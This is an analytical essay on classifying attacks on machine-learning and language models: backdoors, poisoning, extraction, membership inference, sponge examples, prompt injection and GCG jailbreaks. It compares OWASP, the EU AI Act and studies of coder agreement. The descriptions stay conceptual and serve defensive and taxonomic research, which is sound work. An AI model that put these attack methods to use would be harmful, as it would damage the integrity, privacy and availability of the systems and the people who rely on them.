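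The grouping makes sense for large distillation campaigns, which need millions of queries, but less sense for the theft of a language model's final layer, which cost Carlini and colleagues only a few dollars. OWASP cites their paper in the entry and recommends hiding log-probabilities and restricting token adjustments. Those measures address extraction, while time limits on individual queries address sponge examples. A team that considers the entry dealt with after adopting one kind of measure will remain exposed to the other attack. OWASP also writes that extraction "undermines the integrity of the original model", which is hard to follow, since querying a model doesn't change it.

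OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) covers backdoors and calls data poisoning an integrity attack, because tampering with training data affects the accuracy of a model's predictions. But its examples go beyond integrity. One scenario is a backdoor that leads to "data exfiltration", and one listed vulnerability is that users unknowingly enter sensitive information that later appears in outputs.

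Poisoning a document store by planting a false document for the search step to find could also be filed under either of two OWASP entries. OWASP counts manipulating embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search step uses to compare texts, as poisoning. It also has a separate entry, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", for systems that retrieve documents.

The 2026 edition keeps the ten categories but reorders them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains that OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and OWASP recast it around "cost asymmetry", meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending very little.

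Sponge examples and decoy problems fit the new description exactly, but extraction fits it worse than before. A company that pays the advertised price for every answer and uses the answers to train a competing model may do the owner great harm, but it hasn't forced the owner to spend disproportionately on computing. If extraction still belongs to the entry, it has moved up four places with it. But the reasons Invicti gives for the rise, such as reasoning models and chains of tools, concern the cost of computation, so the new rank is poor evidence that model theft has become more urgent.

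Data and Model Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth and now includes subverting fine-tuning. Invicti doesn't mention any change that would separate poisoning meant to cause errors from poisoning meant to cause leaks.

OWASP handles some of the overlap through cross-references. Its Unbounded Consumption entry now points to a separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, and an appendix maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk. NIST's attack taxonomy is not among the nine that Invicti names, so a team that wants NIST's attack identifiers for Unbounded Consumption has to match them by hand and would need at least .014 and .031.

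The OWASP AI Exchange divides part of its material by life cycle stage. Its chapter *3. Development-time threats* includes a control for protecting training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation while developers build a system. Inserting a backdoor fits there, but the chapter's advice on agents shows how hard it is to keep to one period. It covers the poisoning of plan libraries and templates, then adds that plan stores used at runtime also fall under a different control, for the integrity of data that supplements a model's input. Corrupting a stored plan may therefore fall under two parts of the guide, depending on when the agent reads it.

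### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

A gap in a voluntary framework is an inconvenience, whereas a gap in a law can determine what a company has to do. Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act concerns the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or sort emergency calls. It begins with a general duty: these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists what the technical measures must address where appropriate:

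- data poisoning, meaning manipulation of the training data
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list mixes attack methods with their results, but this does little harm here because a provider has to guard against everything on it and needn't assign each attack to a single heading. Poisoning that exposes training records falls under both data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Extraction and membership inference fit under confidentiality, and a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble mentions membership inference by name. The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than NIST does, as manipulating components used in training. Editing the weights of a finished model therefore falls outside the definition, though the general duty would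 still apply.

A sponge example that produces a correct answer is harder to classify, and on a narrow reading the specific list leaves it out. The item on inputs designed to cause mistakes, which the Act glosses as "adversarial examples or model evasion", doesn't fit because the model makes no mistake. The list mentions confidentiality but not availability. "Model flaws" could be stretched to include a weakness that makes some inputs very slow to process, but if it covered every exploitable weakness, most of the other items would be unnecessary.

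The Act can be read more broadly by starting from its general duty. It says the measures "shall include" those on the list, which suggests the list is incomplete. It also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A system that assigns an emergency call the right priority ten minutes late has not achieved its purpose, so an attacker who causes the delay has altered its performance. This argument doesn't apply to an attack that only raises the operator's bill, because the system still achieves its purpose.

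The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital components, gives some support to both readings of Article 15 of the AI Act. It expressly requires protection against denial-of-service attacks, which shows that EU legislators can name the threat when they want to. But for high-risk AI systems that fall under both laws, meeting its security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so it is odd to read that article as not covering availability.

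The broader reading is better when a delay defeats the system's purpose, because it relies on the Act's own definition and doesn't require treating a correct answer as a mistake. Even under that reading, it is unclear whether a registered customer who sends sponge examples counts as an "unauthorised" third party, since the customer has permission to use the service, though presumably not to disable it. A technical standard that named availability attacks would remove much of the doubt for providers.

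As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later dates apply only if an amendment to that effect is in force, so a provider should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on them.

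## Do people and classifiers agree on where an attack belongs?

Two analysts who use different frameworks will often classify the same attack differently. Analysts who use the same framework can also disagree if its categories overlap or its definitions leave room for judgement. Researchers check for such disagreement by having two or more people, or language models, classify the same attacks independently. For attacks on AI systems, most of the evidence comes from three 2026 studies, none of which was designed to test straddling attacks.

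### Correcting for chance

Truong-Le and colleagues, who recorded insertion and activation separately in their review of attacks on AI agents, also gave each attack one of eight main classes. Before comparing notes, two coders classified the same 159 attacks and chose the same class for 125 of them, or 78.62%. But two people who picked classes at random would also match now and then. Kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

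κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that perfect raters could achieve beyond chance (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Truong-Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 for the main class. The chance agreement follows from the formula:

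- 0.75 × (1 − Pₑ) = 0.7862 − Pₑ
- 0.25 × Pₑ = 0.0362
- Pₑ = 0.145

The coders would therefore have agreed about 14.5% of the time by chance. This is slightly higher than the 12.5% expected with eight equally common classes, because some classes are more common than others. A kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement by a widely used rule of thumb, although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

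Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item gets the same answer. The two coders agreed 98.98% of the time on whether a paper had an empirical component, yet kappa was about 0. This would happen if one coder answered yes for all 98 papers and the other for 97. They would agree on 97 papers, the same number expected by chance, so a single disagreement would bring kappa to 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this distortion becomes noticeable when about 60% of items fall in one category, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, is less affected.

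### Which questions get consistent answers

The main class was the field on which the coders agreed best. These are all the fields for which Truong-Le and colleagues tabulate agreement:

| Field | Pairs compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main class of the attack | 159 | 78.62% | 0.75 |
| Whether a source proposed a safeguard, tested it or both | 164 | 72.56% | 0.55 |
| Where the evidence for a safeguard came from | 163 | 69.94% | 0.51 |
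| Whether the paper is a systematic review of knowledge | 98 | 95.92% | 0.48 |
| Type of safeguard, such as prevention or detection | 165 | 69.09% | 0.41 |
| What the safeguard protects | 154 | 40.91% | 0.37 |
| Whether the paper has evidence on attacks | 98 | 88.78% | 0.28 |
| Role of the paper | 98 | 67.35% | 0.26 |
| Whether the paper has evidence on safeguards | 98 | 82.65% | 0.24 |

Ranking the rows by percentage agreement would change their order. Coders agreed on whether there was evidence on attacks for 88.78% of papers, but chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. They agreed on which part of the system a safeguard protects for only 40.91% of safeguards, where chance would have produced about 6%. The second result is better relative to chance but still poor. If two trained readers disagree on most safeguards, a table that matches defences to attacks depends heavily on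 who filled it in.

The table has no row for insertion, activation or the attacker's objective. Agreement varied so much from field to field that we can't infer the reliability of these three from the 0.75 for the main class.

Iyer and colleagues measured agreement at three levels of detail on a second scheme, their matrix of four targets and six techniques. Two experts reviewed 115 attacks. Separately, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already classified.

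| Level | Categories | Two experts | Kappa, experts | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 93.9% | Not reported | 94.5% |
| Target and technique (one cell) | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 | 80.5% |
| Individual entry in the taxonomy | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 | 63.0% |

The experts' figure for the target follows from the seven attacks that they assigned to different targets.

A target is what the attacker is after, such as stolen information, and a technique is the layer of defence that the attack gets past. The models placed 39 attacks in different cells, but for 28 of these they agreed on the target and differed only on the technique. They most often confused persuading a model to misbehave with disguising the request so that a filter misses it, and a prompt can easily do both.

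It is also easier to agree on the target because three quarters of the taxonomy's entries share the same one, bypassing a model's safety training. If the 200 attacks had the same mix as the taxonomy, chance agreement would be about 58% on the target and 15% on the cell, giving kappas of roughly 0.87 and 0.77. A gap therefore remains after correcting for chance, but its size is uncertain because Iyer and colleagues deliberately included more attacks from the rarer categories.

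The experts' figures are probably somewhat too high, because both experts started from the same suggestion, Gemini's answer, and judged whether it was correct. One expert accepted 92% of the answers and the other 72%. In 29 of their 34 disagreements over the individual entry, one accepted Gemini's choice and the other proposed something more specific.

Having more categories does not always reduce agreement. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) had six language models label harmful requests by subject. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow subjects such as keylogging and password cracking, but 0.37 for malware, which overlaps with many of the others. These labels describe what a user asks a model to help with, not attacks on the model, but the result fits the pattern in the matrix that coders agree less on categories that closely resemble others, whether the categories are broad or narrow.

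### Agreeing on what to count

People have to decide what counts as a single attack before they can classify it. Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders read the same sources and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Only 164 of their 367 identifiers (45%) appeared in both lists. For safeguards, one coder recorded 412 and the other 218, with 172 in common.

Kappa covers only the attacks that both coders recorded. If each unmatched attack counted as a disagreement, the coders would have agreed on 125 of 367, or 34%. That understates their agreement, because the coders may have understood an attack the same way even when one split it and the other recorded it whole. But the kappa of 0.75 overstates how well a second team could reproduce the catalogue, and Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture disagreements about finding or splitting attacks.

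Straddling attacks are especially likely to be excluded from this calculation. One coder might record poisoning followed by membership inference as a single attack on privacy, while another records one attack on integrity and one on privacy. They disagree on the question a taxonomy has to settle, but their disagreement would appear only among the unmatched records.

Inconsistent names add to the difficulty. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known method, GCG, under 29 names in 376 papers. GCG searches for strings of text that make a language model ignore its safety training. Someone compiling a catalogue from titles and abstracts could easily count it several times.

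### Where the disagreements fall

Truong-Le and colleagues describe one disagreement over classification in full. It concerned a backdoor whose trigger took effect while an agent was using a tool. One coder classed it as an attack on tools, because the harmful behaviour appeared there, and the other classed it as a backdoor. Adjudication under rules fixed beforehand settled on backdoor, because the main class follows an attack's cause rather than where its effect appears. Both descriptions were true, but the scheme allowed only one main class.

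The experts' disagreements over which cell of the matrix an attack belonged in were concentrated in two parts of the taxonomy. They disagreed on 6 of 15 attacks that disclose information, such as extraction and membership inference, and on 4 of 15 that disrupt a service, such as slowdowns, compared with 6 of the other 85. Samples of 15 are small, but the difference is large, and these kinds of attack have also been hard to classify elsewhere. One disputed case was the extraction of documents from a retrieval system, which could count as taking control of the system or as stealing its information.

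The third study is much larger and less careful about its categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used 6,639 incidents from public databases to check OWASP's ranking of risks. Both work on the OWASP list, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document. Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each assigned every incident to one of 20 entries or marked it as out of scope. These were the ten published risks, six candidates for future editions and four narrower risks that OWASP had merged into broader ones.

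Lambros and Wilson then estimated the precision of the labels, the share of incidents labeled with an entry that belong under it. Precision was 93% for both Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, 31% for Hidden Context Exposure, and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

The models confused Vector and Embedding Weaknesses mainly with Data and Model Poisoning. The two entries overlap in cases such as a poisoned document store.

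Embedding attacks are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a collection has 10 embedding incidents and 1,000 poisoning incidents. If the models find all 10 but also move 7% of the poisoning incidents into the embedding category, that category will hold 80 incidents and have a precision of 12.5%, even if the models classify most poisoning incidents correctly.

The confusion between Hidden Context Exposure and Prompt Injection has a different source. The hidden context includes instructions that a developer gives a model out of the user's sight. An attacker may expose these instructions to write a better injection that overrides them. The incident then includes both a leak and the attack that the leak made possible, as when a spammer copies a filter before evading it. A classifier that must choose one label will leave out either the leak or the injection.

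In another example from Lambros and Wilson, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three entries because it is misleading content, an abuse of AI as a weapon, and an attack through video instead of text. They attribute the overlap to the categories themselves, which human reviewers also found hard to separate.

Their answer key is weak, however. A single reviewer, the project's author, labelled 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' votes and again afterwards. The first label differed from the models' consensus on about 75% of incidents, or roughly 900, and the final label differed on 553. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in at least 350 or so cases. Seeing the votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or may simply have swayed them. A second reviewer could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

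Lambros and Wilson are also unclear about how they treat irrelevant incidents. They count 2,394 incidents that the models' consensus placed out of scope, but later write that their base classifier never uses the out-of-scope label, even though about 38% of the answer key has it.

Their analysis includes a kappa of about 0.20, which compares two rankings of the risks, one from a survey of about 29 practitioners and one from the incident counts. Prompt Injection, for example, came first in the survey and twelfth in the incidents. The kappa's 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance. It doesn't measure whether people assign the same incident to the same category, though it is easy to misread that way.

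### What a misplaced attack can hide

Errors in classification matter most when somebody uses a grid to look for gaps. Five of the 24 cells in Iyer and colleagues' matrix are empty:

- bypassing safety training through instructions hidden in outside content
- stealing information through instructions hidden in outside content
- stealing information through images, audio or video
- disrupting a service through images, audio or video
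- hijacking a system by manipulating the model's internals

The fourth cell should not be empty. Iyer and colleagues' own collection includes altered video that makes a model produce more than 200 times as many tokens, but the classification put such attacks in neighbouring cells. The second cell should not be empty either, since existing benchmarks already test that kind of theft. At least two of the five gaps therefore reflect how the attacks were sorted more than what attackers can do. This is not surprising, given that two models disagreed on the cell for one attack in five.

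Iyer and colleagues also used the matrix to check which attacks public benchmarks cover. HarmBench covers four cells, all of them ways of bypassing safety training, but covers two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the same two additional cells, which are hidden instructions that hijack an agent and hidden instructions that steal information. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells, or 4 if partial coverage doesn't count. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add none. The overlap between InjecAgent and AgentDojo contradicts Iyer and colleagues' description of the first three benchmarks as having no cells in common, though HarmBench does share none with the other two.

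None of the six benchmarks covers any cell for disrupting a service or for attacking a model's internals, which is where membership inference falls in the matrix. A benchmark that checks only whether an output is harmful cannot detect a sponge example that gets a correct answer. To detect one, it would also have to record tokens, time and cost.

This finding is more reliable than the list of empty cells because it doesn't depend on fine distinctions between techniques. Merging columns of the matrix would not create a test for service disruption. Coverage looks much better when measured by entries instead of cells. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy's entries, because benchmark designers and attack researchers have concentrated on the same problems.

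### An experiment on straddling attacks

The three studies leave out many of the attacks that most need testing. Iyer and colleagues excluded attacks during training, which rules out most backdoors and all poisoning of training data. Truong-Le and colleagues included only attacks that affect agents, so membership inference against a hospital's classifier would not qualify. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many incidents their classifier missed for three entries, including Data and Model Poisoning and Unbounded Consumption, where OWASP puts backdoors, extraction and sponge examples. None of the studies reports a test with coders from outside the project, who would have only the written definitions to go on.

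A better experiment would start with written descriptions of about 200 straddling attacks and a similar number of ordinary ones, such as plain evasion. The margin of error on percentage agreement is about 7 points with 200 descriptions and about 14 with 50. All coders should receive the same descriptions, so that disagreements about categories aren't mixed with disagreements about which attacks to count. A separate exercise could give them the original papers and compare the attacks they list.

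Two groups of coders, none of whom helped design the schemes, would label the attacks. The first would give each attack a single category. The second would fill in separate fields for insertion and activation, and answer yes or no for each kind of damage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt-based attacks on language models, already gives each method every label that applies, so that one dominant label does not hide a combination.

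Forcing coders to choose a single category can make them appear to disagree when they agree. Suppose two coders both conclude that a poisoning attack violates integrity and privacy. If each must name only one and chooses by tossing a coin, their answers will match only half the time.

Ordinary kappa cannot score the second group's answers on damage, because it requires each item to have exactly one category. Moons and Vandervieren offer a version that drops this requirement. It treats each category as a yes-or-no question, adds up the agreement beyond chance across all categories, and divides the total by the maximum possible. For example, suppose two coders agree on whether integrity applies for 90% of attacks and on whether privacy applies for 80%, and each coder answers yes half the time on both questions. Chance agreement is then 50% on each question, so kappa is (0.40 + 0.30) / (0.50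 + 0.50) = 0.70.

The important result would be how much agreement drops from ordinary to straddling attacks within each group. A large drop in the first group alone would mean that the single category causes the disagreement. A drop in both would mean that people read the attacks or the definitions differently, which extra fields would not fix. If neither group showed a drop, straddling attacks would be less of a practical problem than they appear.

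Researchers could give language models the same test, but only once they know how well people do. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that followed this order, with two experts and eight models classifying 10 incidents by their harms and causes. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a form of kappa that gives credit for near misses, so a model that disagreed with one of them was not necessarily wrong. Some models' answers also varied between runs: over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. After the researchers revised the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies, but the researchers had developed the revisions on the same 10 incidents. A proper test would include attacks that researchers had not used to revise the instructions.

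High agreement would not prove that a scheme is useful. If coders had to file every attack under "integrity", they would all agree, but the labels would not distinguish one attack from another. The experiment therefore needs a third group, who would see only the labels and answer questions about each attack, such as when the attacker had to act, whose information leaked and which defence might have stopped it. Their answers would measure how much the labels convey about each attack.

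## Which axes hold up when tested on these cases?

In the 1990s, researchers who catalogued software flaws and computer break-ins worked out criteria for judging a taxonomy. Those criteria apply just as well to the four axes for attacks on machine learning: stage, damage, capability and knowledge.

### What a classification should do

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, drew on nine years of incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, which responds to security emergencies on the internet. They ask that categories be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Acceptance depends on who adopts a scheme, but four criteria cover the rest:

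- One value per case: an attack fits only one category on an axis.
- Full coverage: every attack fits some category.
- Repeatability: different people put the same attack in the same category.
- Usefulness: someone who knows the category learns something about the attack.

Howard and Longstaff expect any taxonomy to fall short on some criteria, because it only approximates reality. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a category called "other" lets a taxonomy cover every case, but readers learn nothing from it.

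Usefulness is hard to test in that general form, but *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) gives two more specific goals. A taxonomy should show what related flaws have in common, so that engineers can prevent them, and it should help designers anticipate flaws in their own systems. This suggests two further tests: whether the attacks in a category share defences, and whether the taxonomy points to undiscovered attacks.

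### How one flaw ends up in several classes

Bishop and Bailey took their standard from biology, where two animals of the same species always belong to the same genus, family and order. They examined three schemes for classifying software flaws and showed that two known flaws could each fit more than one class in all three.

An old flaw in xterm, a Unix program that opens a terminal window, shows how this happens. The program ran with an administrator's powers and could log to a file the user named. It checked that the user had permission to write to the file, then opened it. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to the system's password file, and xterm would write there instead.

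The class depends partly on the observer's viewpoint. Someone examining xterm sees a program that didn't properly check what it was opening, but someone examining the operating system sees that it let one process change what a file name referred to while another was relying on it.

How a flaw is classified also depends on how broadly it is described. Described narrowly, the xterm flaw is a missing check that both steps refer to the same file. More broadly, it is a race between two processes, or simply a mistake in the program's logic. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documents 50 real flaws and has separate headings for validation errors, errors in the ordering of steps, and other logic errors. The xterm flaw could correctly go under any of these headings.

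The class of an attack on machine learning also depends on who describes it and in how much detail. When a backdoored detector misreads a stop sign, a driver sees a wrong answer, the developer sees corrupted training data, and the company that bought the detector sees a dishonest supplier. When poisoning exposes other people's records, the planted records alone violate integrity, but the whole attack violates privacy.

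One solution is to classify every attack from the same viewpoint. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, always take the system owner's view and classify the technique separately from the result. Howard and Longstaff similarly define an attack as a series of steps towards a result that the owner or administrator has not approved. They also fix the level of detail by separating an attack from an incident, which is a group of related attacks. A spammer who copies a filter and then evades it has carried out two attacks in one incident.

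Labelling every case from the owner's viewpoint should make labels more repeatable, but the owner isn't always the one harmed. Under Howard and Longstaff's definition, an author who tests a model for traces of her book could be an attacker, while a hospital that lets an insurer run membership inference on its patients has not been attacked. A record of membership inference therefore has to name the person or organisation harmed.

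### The five attacks side by side

The table describes the usual form of each attack. "None" under insertion means that the attacker plants nothing.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Insertion | Activation | Property violated, and for whom | What it makes possible next | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Training data or the model, and often the trigger | Before the model reaches its user | An input containing the trigger | Integrity, for the user and anyone relying on the answers | Repeated use of the same trigger | Screening training data; searching for triggers; checking actions |
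| Model extraction | Queries | None | The queries, as answers accumulate | Confidentiality, for the model's owner | Evasion practised on the copy; a rival product | Less detailed outputs; limits on accounts and queries |
| Membership inference | Queries, plus a copy of the record | None | The query | Privacy for a person, confidentiality for a data owner, both or neither | An insurer's decision; a copyright claim | Differential privacy |
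| Sponge example | An input, or a document the model reads | In deployment | As soon as the model processes it | Availability, for others who have to wait; otherwise only a cost to the operator | A suspended service; a car that reacts late | Limits on computation per input or task |
| Poisoning that exposes data | Training data or a pretrained model, plus queries | Before or during training | The attacker's later queries | Privacy for other contributors, or confidentiality for a company | The same uses as membership inference; recovery of whole records | Differential privacy; screening training data; checksums |

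Some cells contain alternatives because the attack's name doesn't determine which one applies. An analyst examining a particular incident could usually choose between them. But "both or neither" may remain the correct entry even when the analyst knows everything about the incident.

### Stage and damage

The stage axis works well for extraction, membership inference and sponge examples, which take place entirely in deployment. It also separates what a developer must check before release from what an operator must monitor afterwards. Backdoors and poisoning meant to expose private data don't fit a single stage, because the attacker plants something at one stage and benefits at another.

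Biggio and Roli call an attacker "causative" if they can manipulate both training and test data, and "exploratory" if they can manipulate only test data. A backdoor attacker who also places the trigger at test time therefore fits in a single category, causative. But the category then describes which data the attacker can manipulate rather than when the attack happens, and it doesn't distinguish someone who poisons a spam filter once from someone who returns months later with a trigger.

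The damage axis is usually the most informative for victims, who want to know what they have lost. Howard and Longstaff considered a simple version with three results: corruption, leakage and denial of service. They found that many individual attacks fit just one of these, but some intruders only want more access, and others use a computer's resources without slowing anyone else down.

Both exceptions have counterparts among the five attacks. A sponge example that raises a company's bill without delaying its customers uses resources but doesn't deny anyone service. A spammer who copies a filter is better placed for the next attack, much like an intruder who has gained access. Howard and Longstaff added "increased access" and "theft of resources" to their own list of results. The second would cover a sponge example that only costs money.

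Their vocabulary is also stricter about theft, reserving "steal" for taking something away from its owner and using "copy" when the original stays in place. By that definition, model extraction is always copying, since the owner still has the model, though the owner loses secrecy and perhaps customers.

Membership inference needs a second entry for the injured party, not more categories. With that entry, the damage axis can classify all five attacks if it allows more than one answer.

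### Capability and knowledge

Defenders can use the capability axis to decide what access to remove. An attacker who can't contribute training data can't poison it, whatever their aim. But attacks and capabilities don't match up one to one. Extraction, membership inference and many sponge examples need only query access, although their effects are quite different. Backdoors need different kinds of access depending on how the attacker plants them and whether the trigger occurs naturally.

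The rule of one value per case also fits this axis poorly. An attacker who poisons a dataset and later queries the model has two capabilities, and the attack needs both. Listing everything the attacker must control is more accurate than choosing a single category.

The attacker's knowledge is a useful axis in testing because, as Biggio and Roli explain, an evaluation against an attacker who knows everything gives an upper limit on the damage to expect. But knowledge describes a particular attacker better than a kind of attack, since each of the five attacks comes in versions for attackers who know different amounts. For example, someone can find a sponge example by using the model's parameters or just by timing its responses.

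This axis does not hold up for extraction, because extraction changes what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli noted that an attacker with limited knowledge can use privacy attacks to learn more about the target, but their list of what the attacker knows, θ = (D, X, f, w), covers that knowledge at only one moment.

The first item on the list, D, is the training data, and an attacker may know part of it. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and is trying to find out whether it belongs to D. If it does, the attacker already knows part of D, so nobody can fill in that entry correctly until the attack is over.

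### Do attacks in one category share defences?

The five attacks form ten pairs, and the joint table lists a common defence for only two. Screening training data applies to both backdoors and poisoning for privacy, and differential privacy applies to both membership inference and poisoning for privacy. A good axis would group attacks that share a defence and separate those that don't.

| Axis | Attacks in the same category | Pairs in the same category | Pairs with a common defence |
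|---|---|---|---|
| Stage, by the attacker's first step | Backdoor and poisoning for privacy; extraction, membership inference and sponge example | 4 | 1 |
| Damage, with one heading for privacy and confidentiality | Extraction, membership inference and poisoning for privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Damage, with separate headings | Membership inference and poisoning for privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Capability, by whether the attacker needs more than access to deployment inputs | The same as for stage | 4 | 1 |

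The damage rows show the typical case, in which membership inference and poisoning harm people rather than companies. The knowledge axis has no row because its value can vary within each of the five attacks.

Separating privacy from confidentiality avoids grouping two pairs of attacks that have no defence in common, which supports the separation. But every row misses one of the two pairs that do share a defence. Poisoning for privacy shares one defence with backdoors and another with membership inference, so no axis that puts it in a single category can show both pairs.

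The result depends on what counts as a defence. If "monitoring queries" counted, it would apply to extraction, membership inference and sponge examples, and all four pairs in the stage row would have a common defence. Stage would then look like an excellent axis, but a team would still need to know what to look for. A monitor that measures computing time can catch a sponge example but miss the three short messages that extract a spam filter.

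Truong-Le and colleagues found a similar pattern among attacks on AI agents. They matched eight classes of attack with eight families of defences and described the result as many-to-many. For example, a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool needs defences against both the trigger and the tool call, but its class points more clearly to defences against the trigger.

Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed breaking each flaw into "primitive conditions", small facts about a system that must hold for the flaw to exist. Preventing one of these conditions may also prevent flaws that nobody has discovered. A backdoor planted through public text needs a poisoned document to reach the training set, the model to learn from it, and the trigger to reach the finished model. Poisoning for privacy shares the first two conditions, and each condition suggests its own defence. Comparing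 attacks by their conditions therefore reveals overlaps that a single category leaves out, though listing the conditions takes more work than choosing a category.

### Did the empty cells predict anything?

Biggio and Roli's 2017 grid left two cells empty: availability through test data and privacy through training data. Sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021, fit the first cell. Poisoning that exposes training records, which Tramèr and colleagues published in 2022, fits the second. The grid therefore seems to have pointed to two attacks before researchers built them.

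But Biggio, Roli and colleagues had already described both combinations in 2014. Their example of a privacy attack through training data targeted a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker adds malicious PDFs with features that identify a particular author to the training set, then checks whether the detector flags other PDFs with the same features. The results may leak private information about the people who wrote other files in the training set. The team also considered attacks on availability in deployment possible, though not of interest at the time. The ideas already existed, so the dashes in the grid marked a shortage of well-known attacks.

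In 2017, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that a malicious supplier of training code can make a model memorise its training data and recover the data later. The attacker that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2022 needs much less access.

The column headings made the gaps look larger than they were. In their text, Biggio and Roli define an availability violation as one that compromises the normal functions available to legitimate users. A very slow model can do that, but the grid's heading mentions only misclassifications. The privacy heading refers to "querying strategies", which are a method and not a kind of damage, so a reader looking for ways to violate privacy would naturally think of deployment.

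Computer security researchers had long known that a program can slow a computer down without causing errors. In 1988, the Internet Worm copied itself until infected computers had no processing capacity left for anything else. It was not written to damage files, and the excessive copying was apparently a mistake. Researchers would have found the availability cell easier to fill if they had started from the worm instead of from a detector's errors.

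The same 2017 paper contains a formula that is arguably a better guide to new attacks than the grid. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

S* = arg max A(S′, θ), over all S′ in Φ(S)

Here S is the attacker's initial set of samples, Φ(S) is the set of changes they can make to it, θ is what they know, and A measures how well the attack works. "Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest score. Biggio and Roli use the formula for evasion and for poisoning that causes errors. If A is instead the energy the model uses on a deployment input, the formula describes the search for a sponge example. If S contains training records and A measures how clearly the model's answers reveal whether a target record was in the training data, it describes poisoning that compromises privacy.

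The formula therefore suggests an attack for anything a person might want to increase, including things with no column in the grid. It doesn't show which attacks are feasible, and someone still has to think of the score. The grid's advantage is that it shows combinations people have overlooked.

Separating an owner's confidentiality from a person's privacy adds such a combination: corrupting training data to expose the owner's secrets. An attacker might, for instance, plant examples that teach a chatbot to repeat its developer's hidden instructions. None of the five attacks in the table does this in its usual form, though somebody may already have built one that does. A tester could try it without waiting for a published example.

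Two filled cells are a small sample, and some gaps in a grid come from how people sorted the attacks. An empty cell is worth investigating, but filling it supports the taxonomy only if its designers predicted beforehand that the attack should be possible, and if the attack could not have been predicted from other taxonomies.

### One category, or several listings

The simplest way to classify a straddling attack is to assign it to a single category and add a rule for ties. Truong-Le and colleagues have several such rules. An attack counts as memory and document poisoning only if it can't work without corrupting the stored information. If the store merely delivers an instruction, the attack counts as prompt injection. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool is still classified as a backdoor unless the attacker manipulated the tool's interface.

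The clearest advantage of exclusive categories is that they make counting simple. Truong-Le and colleagues put each of 284 attacks in one of eight classes, so the 70 tool attacks make up 24.65% of the total. Papers can appear under several classes, so the counts by paper add up to 137 even though there are only 98 papers. Tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection leads by number of papers, 38 to 21. Anyone who quotes a share needs to know which total it refers to.

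A single category also helps an organisation assign responsibility. If a backdoor causes a model to misuse a tool and the incident goes to both the model team and the tool team, each may assume the other is handling it. A tie-break rule assigns the incident to one team, which can ask for help.

Short lists are also easier to teach. Howard and Longstaff quote a complaint that a list of eight attack types is less intuitive and harder to remember than a list of three basic threats. A newcomer can learn integrity, availability and confidentiality in a few minutes and then classify most ordinary attacks correctly.

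A tie-break rule gives an attack one label, but the attack still belongs to both categories. If poisoning meant to breach privacy is listed under poisoning, a privacy officer who reads only the privacy list will miss it. If it is listed under privacy, the people who screen training data may miss it. The rules also depend on words such as "indispensable", which two analysts may apply differently.

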